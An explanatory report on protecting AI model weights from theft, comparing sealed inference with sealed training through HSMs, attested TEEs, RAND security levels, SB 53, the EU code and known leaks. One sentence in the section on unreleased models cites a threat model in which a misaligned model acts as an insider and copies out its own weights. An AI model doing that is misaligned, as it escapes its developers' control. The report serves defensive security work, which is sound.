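# Sealing model weights during training versus during inference

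## What it means to seal a secret, and how a model is trained and served

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A language model consists of a fixed recipe of multiplications and a very large file of weights, and whoever copies the file essentially has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, gives figures for what a thief would gain. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a stolen copy would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief would also need the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, but this is little enough information for an engineer to memorize, and it may be possible to infer it from the weights.

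Encrypting weights on a disk or a network cable is routine, but a chip cannot multiply by a weight it holds only in encrypted form. Sealing here means arranging hardware and software so that people can use the weights but cannot copy them out in readable form. Engineers long ago solved a smaller version of this problem for cryptographic keys. It is less clear whether their solution works for weights, especially those of a model still in training. The running example is a model with one trillion parameters, or weights, which fill 2 terabytes at 16 bits each.

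### How a device can use a key without giving it out

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds cryptographic keys and performs a small set of operations with them. Suppose a company signs its software updates so that customers can detect forgeries. If the signing key is stored in a file on a server, an intruder who reads the file can sign malware from anywhere, for years. If the key is stored in an HSM, the server sends the device a digest of the update, and the device computes the signature internally and returns only the signature. An intruder who takes over the server can still request signatures while the access lasts, but cannot copy the key. Such a key is called non-exportable, meaning that the device will use it on request but never release it in readable form.

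*Data protection in AWS Key Management Service* describes how AWS, Amazon's cloud business, protects keys in the HSMs it runs for customers. An HSM generates the key, encrypts it, and sends the encrypted copy to ordinary long-term storage. The HSM decrypts the key only in its own volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, and only for the few milliseconds an operation takes. Customers refer to the key by an identifier, so the key itself never appears in a request. AWS states that nobody, including its own operators, has a way to view or export a readable key, even during disaster recovery.

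Copies of a non-exportable key leave the device only in encrypted form. Encrypting one key under another is called wrapping, and the standard programming interface for HSMs has detailed rules for it. The current draft of that interface, *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.2* (2025) from the industry standards body OASIS, gives every secret key a set of flags. If the "sensitive" flag is on or the "extractable" flag is off, the key's value cannot appear in plain form outside the device. If "extractable" is off, the key cannot leave even in wrapped form. Other flags determine whether the key may sign, decrypt or wrap other keys, and whether only a wrapping key marked as trusted may wrap it. Another flag records whether the key has ever been extractable, so an auditor can tell whether it was always locked or was locked later.

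Sealing is workable partly because keys are small. The keys that AWS offers for authenticating messages are 256 bits, or 32 bytes, long, and the weights of the example model are 62.5 billion times larger. A device needs very little protected memory to hold 32 bytes, and encrypting, moving and backing them up takes almost no computation, bandwidth or storage.

A key also stays the same no matter how many updates it is used to sign, so a backup remains valid for as long as the key is in use, and two HSMs that hold the same key never have to reconcile versions. An owner who wants a different key makes a new one and retires the old one.

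The permitted operations are few. The OASIS interface has roughly a hundred functions, but about 40 of them are housekeeping, such as opening a session or listing what the device supports, and many of the others each perform only one step of an operation (start, continue or finish). A caller can essentially use a key only to encrypt, decrypt, sign, verify, wrap, unwrap and derive further keys. Cryptographers design these operations so that even millions of results reveal nothing useful about the key. Researchers have nevertheless found composition attacks, which combine permitted operations to leak the secret. Still, the list is short enough for a team of specialists to examine in full.

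### Trusted execution environments and attestation

An HSM cannot run a language model, so for general computation on secret data, chipmakers offer the trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor whose memory the machine's operator and operating system cannot read. Confidential computing means running a workload inside TEEs, with the data encrypted whenever it leaves the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, present it as a way to protect data in use, which encryption in storage and in transit had left exposed.

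Early TEEs were unsuitable for large models. Intel's SGX, for example, had tight memory limits and needed purpose-built software, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Newer processors support confidential virtual machines, which run more or less ordinary programs while hiding them from the operator. These virtual machines can now include GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two ways to connect the processor and GPU. In the older method, the two exchange encrypted data through unprotected memory, and each decrypts what it receives. In the newer one, the hardware encrypts the link between them.

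A TEE is useful to the owner of a secret only if the owner can check that it is genuine, and what it is running, before handing the secret over. Attestation makes this possible by having the hardware sign a statement of which code it has loaded. The signature traces back to a key that the manufacturer fused into the chip. AWS's documentation for its own TEEs, which it calls enclaves, shows how attestation and an HSM work together. For a file of weights, the steps are as follows:

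1. The owner encrypts the weights under a data key, then encrypts the data key under a master key that never leaves an HSM. Both encrypted items can go into ordinary cloud storage, as AWS suggests.
2. The owner attaches a policy to the master key. In the example that AWS gives, the key works only for an enclave whose measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the loaded code, match those in the policy.
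3. The enclave starts up. The hardware measures the code and signs a document that contains the measurements and a public key. The matching private key exists only inside the enclave.
4. The enclave sends this document to the key service along with the encrypted data key. The service verifies the signature and compares the measurements. If somebody has altered one line of the code, the measurements differ and the request fails.
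5. The service decrypts the data key but does not return it in the clear. As AWS explains, it encrypts the reply with the public key from the document, so that only this enclave can open it and go on to decrypt the weights.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, a page by a software vendor, describes the same handover for commercial language models, in which the company that owns the model releases the key to the package containing the weights only after verifying the TEE. In this arrangement, the HSM guards the 32-byte key. The 2 terabytes of weights end up in readable form in GPU memory, where their safety depends on the TEE and the code inside it.

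Attestation identifies that code but does not establish that it is harmless. If the owner approves a program containing a function that writes the weights to an outside disk, the measurements will match and the program will receive the key. RAND therefore asks that a TEE holding weights run only code that reviewers have audited and signed in advance, and that this code be unable to output the weights. Reviewers must audit the code again after every change.

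### One training step

Training repeats one procedure, hundreds of thousands of times in a large run. Each repetition starts with the forward pass, in which the chips push a batch of text through the model layer by layer, multiplying by the weights, until the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The chips store the intermediate results, called activations, for use later in the procedure.

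Next comes the loss, one number that measures how wrong the predictions were. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −log p(correct token)

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. The machines average the loss over all tokens in the batch.

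The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Together these numbers form the gradient, which is used to correct the weights in that training step. The gradient has one number per weight, so the example model produces a trillion numbers at every step.

One copy of the model would take far too long to get through the training text. Companies therefore run many copies side by side, each on different text, and the copies have to agree on a common correction before any of them moves on. They do so through an all-reduce, the operation by which many chips add up their gradients so that each ends with the same total. Only then does the weight update take place. In its simplest form it is

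new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

where the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Real training uses something more elaborate. The software keeps running averages for every weight, the optimizer state, and uses these in place of the raw gradient; they can take up more memory than the weights do. Then the next batch arrives, and the weights that the machines held a moment ago are out of date. At intervals the machines also save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and optimizer state from which the run can restart after a failure.

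### One served request

Serving a model, also called inference, uses only the forward pass. The server splits the user's prompt into tokens and runs them through the model, which produces probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. For each new token, the chips read the weights again, or only some of them, since many large models activate only part of their weights at a time. The chips also keep a temporary cache of intermediate results so that they don't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every token. Serving doesn't change the weights, and the server can discard the cache once the reply is complete.

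Even here, the model must be split across several chips. An NVIDIA H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the example model's weights would fill 25 of them, and these GPUs must pass activations to one another to produce each token.

Inside a TEE, the same request needs a few more steps. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) presents a protocol in which the user's device and the remote enclave first agree on a shared secret. The enclave then attests that it is a genuine H100 in confidential mode. After that, the two exchange encrypted messages, and the prompt is readable only inside the enclave, where the model runs. The protocol is meant to keep users' messages from the cloud operator, but the mechanism is the same when the secret belongs to the model's owner.

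| | One training step | One served request |
|---|---|---|
| Read | A batch of training text, the weights, the optimizer state | The user's prompt, the weights (again for each new token) |
| Written | Activations, gradients, new optimizer state, new weights; at intervals, a checkpoint | A temporary cache |
| Sent between chips | Activations, gradients and, in many set-ups, the weights | Activations |
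| Sent to the outside | Measurements of progress such as the loss; checkpoints, to storage | The text of the reply |

The weights appear in the right-hand column once, as something the chips read. In the left-hand column they appear in every row.

### The phases of a model's life

A model is first pretrained, which means repeating the training step above over an enormous body of text for weeks or months. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug or proving a theorem, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The training machines then adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored, this phase alternates between serving and training, often on different machines.

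Internal testing and use come next, or happen at the same time. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities and ordinary defects, and many of them use it on their own code before any customer sees it. A company that wants to keep its weights private can then release the model in two ways. Customers can send text to the company's servers through a programming interface, or a separate organization can run the model on its own premises. RAND similarly identifies five environments where weights need protection: training, research on trained models, internal deployment, the public interface and on-premises deployment.

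Training and inference can overlap. Researchers test checkpoints in the middle of pretraining, a released model may go through another round of reinforcement learning, and RAND counts customer fine-tuning, a small-scale form of training, among the services a public interface offers. Between rounds of training, though, the weights do not change.

### Whom the seal has to stop

How strong a seal has to be depends on who is trying to break it. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and proposed five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. A system at level 1 can likely stop amateurs, a system at level 2 can likely stop most professional hackers looking for an easy target, and a system at level 3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders.

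Levels 4 and 5 concern states. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions in full. The level 4 attacker is roughly equal to 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, who spend a year and up to $10 million on one target, with a state's infrastructure and legal cover behind them. The most capable countries can mount more than 100 such operations a year. The level 5 attacker has 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, several years, up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades. Only a handful of operations get this priority. RAND words its level 5 standard more cautiously, saying that a level 4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks of its class, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

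The experts disagreed about what the upper levels require. Some thought the level 3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Labs do not publish which level they have reached, but Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, personally estimated in May 2025 that most of the leading ones were finishing level 2 and moving toward level 3, and that a few had perhaps begun on parts of level 4. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn the top level into requirements for data centers.

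For level 5, RAND recommended developing HSM-like devices for AI that would hold the weights, perform inference and a restricted kind of fine-tuning, and be unable to output the weights. In 2024 it knew of no existing implementation, but it expected every production deployment to use such devices eventually. It did not expect the same of training, which it assigned to a network cut off from the outside world. It left open whether the devices could keep their weights synchronized during training and how to stop the weights from leaking through the gradients.

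## How exposed weights are before release

Anyone who proposes sealing weights during training has to explain why models already in public use should not come first. A common answer is that weights are most exposed before release. Many employees work on them directly, no rival has anything as good, and the safeguards that companies tie to a launch may not be in place yet.

Exposure is how many ways a thief has of reaching the weights, and how easy those ways are. Loss is the damage if the theft succeeds. A model can be hard to reach but do great damage if stolen, or be easy to reach and do little, so any claim about the risk to weights before release needs to be tested separately for exposure and loss.

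### Who and what can reach an unreleased model

Most work on an unfinished model requires access to its weights, whereas a customer needs only the text it produces. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings) as activities that need direct access. A researcher who wants to know why a model fails at certain problems may have to examine its activations layer by layer, and it is hard for her to specify in advance what she will need to examine next.

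Experts disagree about how many people should have such access. Some of RAND's interviewees insisted that a company cannot secure its weights without cutting the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. RAND suggests giving staff restricted interfaces, since most uses of a model do not require free access to the whole file. That is plausible for a finished model, but research on an unfinished one is likely to require many exceptions.

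Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept copies of weights on their own laptops, though she expected the practice to become less common. RAND's level 2 benchmark already forbids it. The example model would take up 2 terabytes on a laptop, or 500 gigabytes if compressed to 4 bits per weight, a common way to make a model easier to run. Attackers have exploited personal machines before. RAND recounts that the breach of the password manager LastPass started with media software on an employee's home computer. A patch for the software had been available for more than two years but hadn't been installed.

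The code is another source of exposure. Researchers change it daily, and any program that can read the weights could leak them after a bad or malicious edit. The codebases of leading labs can run to billions of lines, and nobody audits that much code by hand. The figure comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal for a government program to secure AI, written by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on weights.

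A company finds out what a model can do by testing it, which is possible only once much of the training is over. Nevo's proposal includes small, highly secure pilot data centers that would, among other things, take in models found after training to be critical to protect. By then the weights have spent months on an ordinary cluster. Moving them does not delete the copies made earlier, and RAND warns that one forgotten, poorly guarded copy can defeat an otherwise thorough defense.

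Finally, the model itself may be a threat. Thiergart and the SL5 Standard both treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider that might try to copy its own weights out. This danger continues after release, but before release testers know less about how the model behaves.

### What release adds

These routes all stay open after release, because researchers keep studying and fine-tuning the model and the company keeps its old copies. Release also adds the public interface and, for some models, installation on another organization's premises.

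The public interface matters mainly because it rules out isolation, since customers expect a commercial model to be online at all hours. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend any internet-connected system against a capable and determined state. Its level 5 benchmark therefore puts weights on a completely disconnected network, with an exception for those in production use. A company can at least in principle disconnect a training cluster, because no customer needs to reach it, but it cannot do the same with a product. Thiergart listed whether inference could continue at all among the open problems of level 5.

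An interface also lets outsiders attack a model without breaking into anything. In model extraction, an attacker tries to reconstruct the weights from many replies. In distillation, the attacker trains a different model on the replies to imitate the original, without obtaining the original weights. RAND's level 3 benchmark limits the number of requests per set of credentials partly for this reason. Only staff and invited testers can query an unreleased model, so outsiders have to gain access before they can try either attack.

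A model's weights can sit on as many machines during training as during serving. At 25 H100 GPUs per copy, a provider with 400 copies of the example model would have its weights on 10,000 chips, and a large training run can occupy that many too. The difference is where the chips are. Training has so far favored a few big sites with fast connections, while a provider with customers around the world has reasons to rent space from several cloud companies in several countries. Each location adds its own technicians, suppliers and government. On-premises installation goes further and puts the weights in a building that somebody else controls. The weights may also be exposed for longer, because a successful product may stay in service for more than a year, far longer than a typical pretraining run.

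Weights are less exposed to outside attack before release than after. Once a model is released, attackers have more sites to target and more time, the public can use the model, and its owner cannot disconnect it. The case for greater exposure before release is stronger for insiders, because a larger share of the work at that stage requires direct access. This matters because RAND regards insiders as one of the biggest risks to a system at level 2, and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most leading labs were only just leaving that level.

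An unreleased model is easier to isolate than a released one, but a company may not accept the inconvenience of isolating it. Being able to disconnect a model does little to protect it while it remains on a connected cluster with hundreds of researchers logged in.

### What a theft would cost, before and after

The SL5 Standard gives the best reason to worry about the period before release. It argues that when a lab is close to fully automating AI research, a frontier model's economic value comes increasingly from research inside the company rather than from serving customers. It cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only a year or two from building its own successors.

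If they are right, a company has good reason to keep its best model to itself for a long time, and perhaps never to sell it. A thief would get something closer to a research staff than a product. The argument depends on how far automation has gone. The drafters make it about labs nearing full automation, and their standard protects only "covered" models, those past capability thresholds that the lab sets for itself. The argument applies much less to a mid-sized model intended mainly for customer service.

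Even without automated research, a frontier model loses commercial value as others catch up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate holds, the cost of matching a model t months later is

cost of matching = original cost × 2^(−t/8)

For Gemini Ultra, which cost nearly $200 million to train, the formula gives savings to a thief of about $71 million after one year and $25 million after two, if the price of computing stays constant. It counts only savings on computation and assumes that the thief has kept up with better methods, so a country that has not kept up would save more.

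If a model can help someone build a weapon, its theft endangers the public until an equally capable model is freely available, no matter how many competitors the owner has by then. Nevo adds that companies suffer only a fraction of the harm a theft can cause, so a company's own estimate of the loss will tend to be low.

An unreleased model may not have gone through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. This makes little difference to a thief because, as Thiergart points out, anyone who has the weights can remove that training. Stealing the earlier version only spares the thief from having to remove it.

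The claim is correct about loss, since a theft before release usually does more damage than the same theft later. To see how loss combines with the chance of theft, suppose that a finished model spends 3 months inside the company and 18 months in service, with a 1% chance of theft in every month. Suppose also that a theft before release causes a loss of 100 units, and that this loss halves every 8 months after release.

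| Phase | Length | Loss if stolen | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, not released | 3 months | 100 throughout | 3.0 |
| In service | 18 months | Falls from 100 to 21 | 9.1 |

The served phase has three times the total expected loss because it lasts longer. For the period before release to matter as much, theft would have to be about three times as likely in each of its months, or the company would have to keep the model internal for about nine months. The second condition is what one would expect from the SL5 argument. There is little evidence on the first, since RAND's feasibility scores compare classes of attackers, not phases of a model's life. The inputs here are invented, but the example shows that "most exposed before release" can be true per month and false overall.

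### What a half-trained checkpoint is worth

During most of a training run there is no finished model to steal, only checkpoints of one that is still improving. The value of these checkpoints is easiest to judge by comparing them with the two assets that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss: finished weights and "algorithmic insights", their term for the methods and know-how behind a model.

| | Half-trained checkpoint | Finished model | Training methods |
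|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief has on the first day | A model as good as training has made it so far | A model ready to run | Nothing that runs |
| What the thief still needs | Chips, data and code to finish the run, or further training to make it useful as it is | Chips for inference | Chips, data and skilled engineers |
| How long it stays valuable | Until a better model is easy to get | Until a better model is easy to get | Possibly for several generations of models |
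| How much there is to carry | 2 terabytes for the example model, more with the optimizer state | 2 terabytes | Sometimes a few sentences |

A thief with a checkpoint from halfway through a $200 million training run could in principle finish the run and save about $100 million, if he also had the optimizer state, the training code and suitable data. A checkpoint from the first week would save him almost nothing. Finishing from the halfway point would still cost the other $100 million and require a cluster that can handle the job. Few organizations can do that, and most of those that can are states or competitors.

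A thief without such a cluster could stop there and use the model he has, which may be better than "half-trained" suggests because the loss falls quickly early in a run and slowly later on. The model would still be a raw text predictor, without the later training that makes it follow instructions and carry out tasks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe those later techniques as typically cheap and sometimes able to improve a model greatly. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining could therefore be worth nearly as much as the finished model to a thief with good techniques of his own. He would have more left to do where reinforcement learning makes up a large part of the whole run.

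An intruder with lasting access to a training cluster can wait and take the final checkpoint. Stealing an earlier one makes sense mainly if the intruder might lose access or wants to study how the training is going. The main danger of a break-in halfway through a run is that the intruder may still have access at the end.

Stealing a finished model gives a thief immediate capability without research, whereas stealing a method helps with every model the thief trains afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that turned text predictors into usable assistants. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

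They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models V3 and R1 competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training on roughly a tenth of the computation, partly because of better methods. They caution against reading too much into this, since analysts put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Stealing methods would reduce the computation a thief needs, but the thief would still need a great many chips.

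Even a perfect seal on the weights during training would not protect the methods in the last row of the table, which would still be in code, documents and people's heads. A monitoring system could notice two terabytes of weights being copied out, but someone can pass on an idea in a phone call. The two kinds of theft also overlap, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

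### What the law requires for unreleased weights

California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, requires large developers to publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, cybersecurity practices that "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025, in an online archive of AI legislation). The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

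The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It applies before launch and whether or not a dangerous capability has appeared. It is less clear whether the duty covers a training run from the first day. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a model weight as a parameter of such a model. Under a literal reading, the duty does not cover a checkpoint at 0.7 × 10^26 operations. But the law's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and intends to use that much computation, which suggests that the legislature meant to include runs in progress.

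The law defines "deploy" but not "release," so "unreleased" is ambiguous. It could mean models that nobody outside the developer can use yet, or weights that the owner has not published, which would include every commercial model offered only through an interface. Under either reading, the law sets no minimum security standard. A developer must describe its practices and follow them, and may redact details for security reasons.

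The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific, but it is voluntary. It gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the European Commission says are few. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later.

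The code's English text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to adequate cybersecurity "along the entire model lifecycle." The opening recitals state that this includes development before a model reaches the market, so training is covered. Signatories must protect a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted." Under this wording, a model's parameters are still unreleased even if millions of people use the model through an interface. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, because stealing it would bring little benefit.

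An appendix lists the measures for unreleased parameters. Signatories keep a register of every device and location where they store parameters, and set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. They encrypt parameters in transport and storage, and decrypt them only for legitimate use, into non-persistent memory. To protect parameters in use, they implement confidential computing "as appropriate," with attested TEEs. The appendix does not distinguish between training and serving, although protecting parameters in use is not equally difficult in the two cases, and the gap is large. A signatory that omits a listed measure must meet the same objective another way.

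Two features weaken the code before release. Signatories may phase in the security measures as a model's capabilities grow, so an early checkpoint can have lighter protection than a late one. They also don't have to send the EU's AI Office their report on the model, including its security, until the model goes on the market, with a possible extension of 15 business days. The AI Office may therefore not learn how a company met its security obligation until training is over, even though the obligation starts during training.

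The code also sets a lower security target than the top of RAND's scale. Signatories choose which attackers to defend against, but they must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such a group as about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. RAND's level 4 attacker has state backing and ten times as many people.

### What the companies have promised

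Company policies have tended to tie security to what a model can do. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could "deploy or store" a model past a capability threshold only with a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, in place. Because the rule covered storage, it applied even to models that Anthropic had not released. A lower standard applied below the threshold. If Anthropic found that a model needed the stricter safeguards and could not provide them at once, it promised to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

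That sentence is from a 2025 version of the policy that has since been replaced, so it doesn't establish what Anthropic promises today. Anthropic lists a version 3.3 that took effect on May 26, 2026, and version 3.4 followed on July 8. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organized differently, around recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and risk reports with external review. It also includes an appendix of notes on the old ASL tiers.

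In 2025, Nevo criticized the security commitments of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned security at RAND's level 2, which is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. He wrote that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo helped write the RAND scale he used to judge both companies, and a company may have defenses that it does not describe in public. Still, level 2 is weak security for a model that dangerous. Both criticisms concern security for models that reach a given capability, and such a threshold protects a model during training only if the company tests often enough to notice when the model crosses it.

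These assessments are also dated. Nevo assessed version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), a comparison of company policies, lists a version 3.0 dated September 22, 2025. The OpenAI document he criticized is from April 2025. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required any of the three companies that meets its revenue and computation thresholds to publish a framework that covers unreleased weights.

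### Known leaks

In 2024 RAND counted one certain leak of a leading model and a second that was open to dispute, neither of which could be undone. In the first, in 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online within days of Meta giving them to approved outside researchers. In the second, in January 2024, an employee of a customer with early access to a model from the French company Mistral posted a compressed version of it online.

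In both cases, the model had finished training and leaked from a copy that its owner had given to outsiders. The cases therefore don't support the claim that weights are most exposed during training. They are better evidence of the risk of sharing weights with other organizations.

Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google, a company that others look to for security, with more than 500 confidential documents about chip design. He apparently did not have to defeat any cryptography. Documents are much easier to carry than 2 terabytes of weights, so the case is better evidence of how know-how is stolen than of how weights would be.

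RAND's count includes no theft during training, but that is weak evidence of safety. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. Owners who do notice have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the new laws don't require them to tell the public. Under SB 53, developers must report access to weights or their theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. They have 15 days to report such an incident to the state, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the state's emergency services office is due to publish anonymized summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. The EU code is stricter about theft itself. Signatories must tell the AI Office, but not the public, within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of its weights.

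## Why serving a finished model can be sealed

Once training ends, the weights are a fixed file, and companies can already buy hardware that lets a server use that file without letting the server's operator read it. This hardware falls short of the HSM-like device that RAND recommended for level 5, because it uses general-purpose chips running a lot of software. But it works at commercial speed, so it is the obvious standard to compare training against.

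### The steps of sealed serving

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design in detail. (Pattern Labs, a security company, has since changed its name to Irregular.) The design involves three parties that do not trust one another: the model's owner, the customers who send prompts, and the provider that runs the machines. It assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the operating system, the network and the storage. Serving then works as follows:

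1. The owner encrypts the weights and the architecture and puts them in storage. The storage can be less secure than the rest of the system, because the files are useless without the key.
2. A loader program on the provider's machine starts the enclave. The enclave has no network connection of its own and can communicate only through one tunnel to the host, which passes messages on.
3. The enclave fetches the encrypted weights through the tunnel and sends its attestation document to the key service.
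4. The key service checks the document and releases the key to the enclave, in the same exchange that AWS's documentation describes.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU, which needs a TEE of its own. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers do exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for models of this size.
6. Prompts come in through the tunnel, ideally encrypted all the way from the customer to the enclave, and replies go out the same way. The weights stay inside.

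The program in the enclave only loads models and runs them. It contains no secrets, so all three parties can read its source code and check that it does nothing with the weights beyond what inference requires. They also need to know that the program on the server came from that source code, since an intruder on the machine that compiles it could add a function that copies the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer to address this with a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Comparing separately compiled copies then reveals any tampering.

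The key service is a more tempting target than the enclave, because whoever can edit its policy can in effect decrypt the weights. An intruder who took over the owner's administrator account at a cloud company could find the encrypted weights in storage, add himself to the policy and request the key. The owner can avoid this by running a key service on its own machines, though building one securely is hard. It can also run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's levels 4 and 5 as effectively requiring the second option. That option is awkward in practice, because some enclaves have no permanent storage, and a key held only in memory is lost when the enclave stops.

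For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server has to load the weights. That would suit a small internal deployment better than a large commercial one. Confidential AI, which sells such systems, says on its page *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* that machines in large deployments start and stop all the time and need to share long-lived secrets. The owner also has to withdraw approval from old versions of the program. Otherwise an attacker can start a retired version with a known flaw, pass attestation and exploit the flaw once the weights have loaded.

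The design covers only the inference computation, not training, fine-tuning or interpretability research. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup could defeat the whole design. They also treat the GPU as a single device and leave out the connections between GPUs, which a large model needs.

Their procedure begins with finished weights, so if training took place outside a TEE, a readable copy already exists when the owner hands the model over. They say the owner can either harden the training servers and destroy the readable copy after encrypting the weights, or train inside a TEE, which they do not attempt. For models that need level 4 or above, they say the owner may want to keep the weights secret even from itself, starting on the first day of pretraining.

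### How the weights reach the GPU

A confidential virtual machine on the processor has to send the decrypted weights to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between the two. Somebody with access to the machine could tap that connection, so the hardware has to encrypt what crosses it.

Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that when the machine starts, the driver on the processor and the firmware on the GPU carry out a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret even if others hear every message. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) report in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that on an H100, the two sides then derive session keys from this master secret, with separate keys for commands and for memory transfers.

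The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts each block of weights and places it in a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary shared memory. Anyone who controls the host can read the buffer but sees only encrypted data. The GPU fetches the block, decrypts it and stores it in its own protected memory. Each block carries a tag that exposes any alteration. The driver and the GPU also count the messages, so resending an old block causes an error.

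The weights then stay in GPU memory in readable form. The hardware destroys the session keys when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, so a restarted server has to agree on new ones.

Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the speed of this path on the B200, a newer GPU than the H100, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Large transfers ran at about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU, but 4-kilobyte transfers ran at only 0.13 gigabytes per second because every transfer has a fixed set-up time. The processor limits the speed because a single core does the encryption for each GPU. Using more threads did not help, and with 16 threads the speed toward the GPU fell to 5.4 gigabytes per second.

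Elsewhere, Asad and Grunseid report a transfer speed to the GPU of 3.5 gigabytes per second, against 51.6 without encryption, and do not reconcile the 3.5 with their figure of 10. The figure of 10 is better supported, because it comes from a series of tests at different sizes and fits the load they measured on the processor core.

Ten gigabytes per second is slow for a GPU but fast enough to load a model. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the example model's 2 terabytes would not fit on a machine with eight of them. At 8 bits per weight, a common format for serving, the model takes up 1 terabyte, or 125 gigabytes per GPU. If all eight GPUs load at once and storage can keep up, the encrypted transfer takes 12.5 seconds, compared with about 2.4 seconds unencrypted. The server does this only once, when it starts.

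Asad and Grunseid could not yet use the newer method, in which the hardware encrypts the link itself, on their machine.

Outsiders can check only part of this system. NVIDIA has opened the source code of some drivers, but most of the confidential computing components remain closed. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to work out the design from patents, talks and intercepted messages. They could not determine which of two security processors inside the GPU signs the attestation report, but they think this doesn't affect security because both are inside the trusted boundary. An owner who relies on the seal is still trusting NVIDIA about much that few others have examined. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats the seal is meant to withstand.

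### What makes serving easy to seal

A server only reads the weights, so the owner can encrypt them once and give every server the same copy, as with a key in an HSM. If a server crashes, it loses some unfinished replies but no part of the model. An approved serving program has no legitimate reason to save the weights anywhere, so an auditor who finds a function that saves them knows something is wrong.

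Serving code can stay the same for weeks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that one well-designed enclave program can load many different models and may not need frequent changes. Infrequent changes help because each one alters the measurements, and somebody has to review the new version before the key service accepts it. The software still needs some updates, sometimes at short notice to fix a newly discovered security flaw, but the owner can develop and test them elsewhere, on a model that is not secret, with the profiling tools that confidential mode disables.

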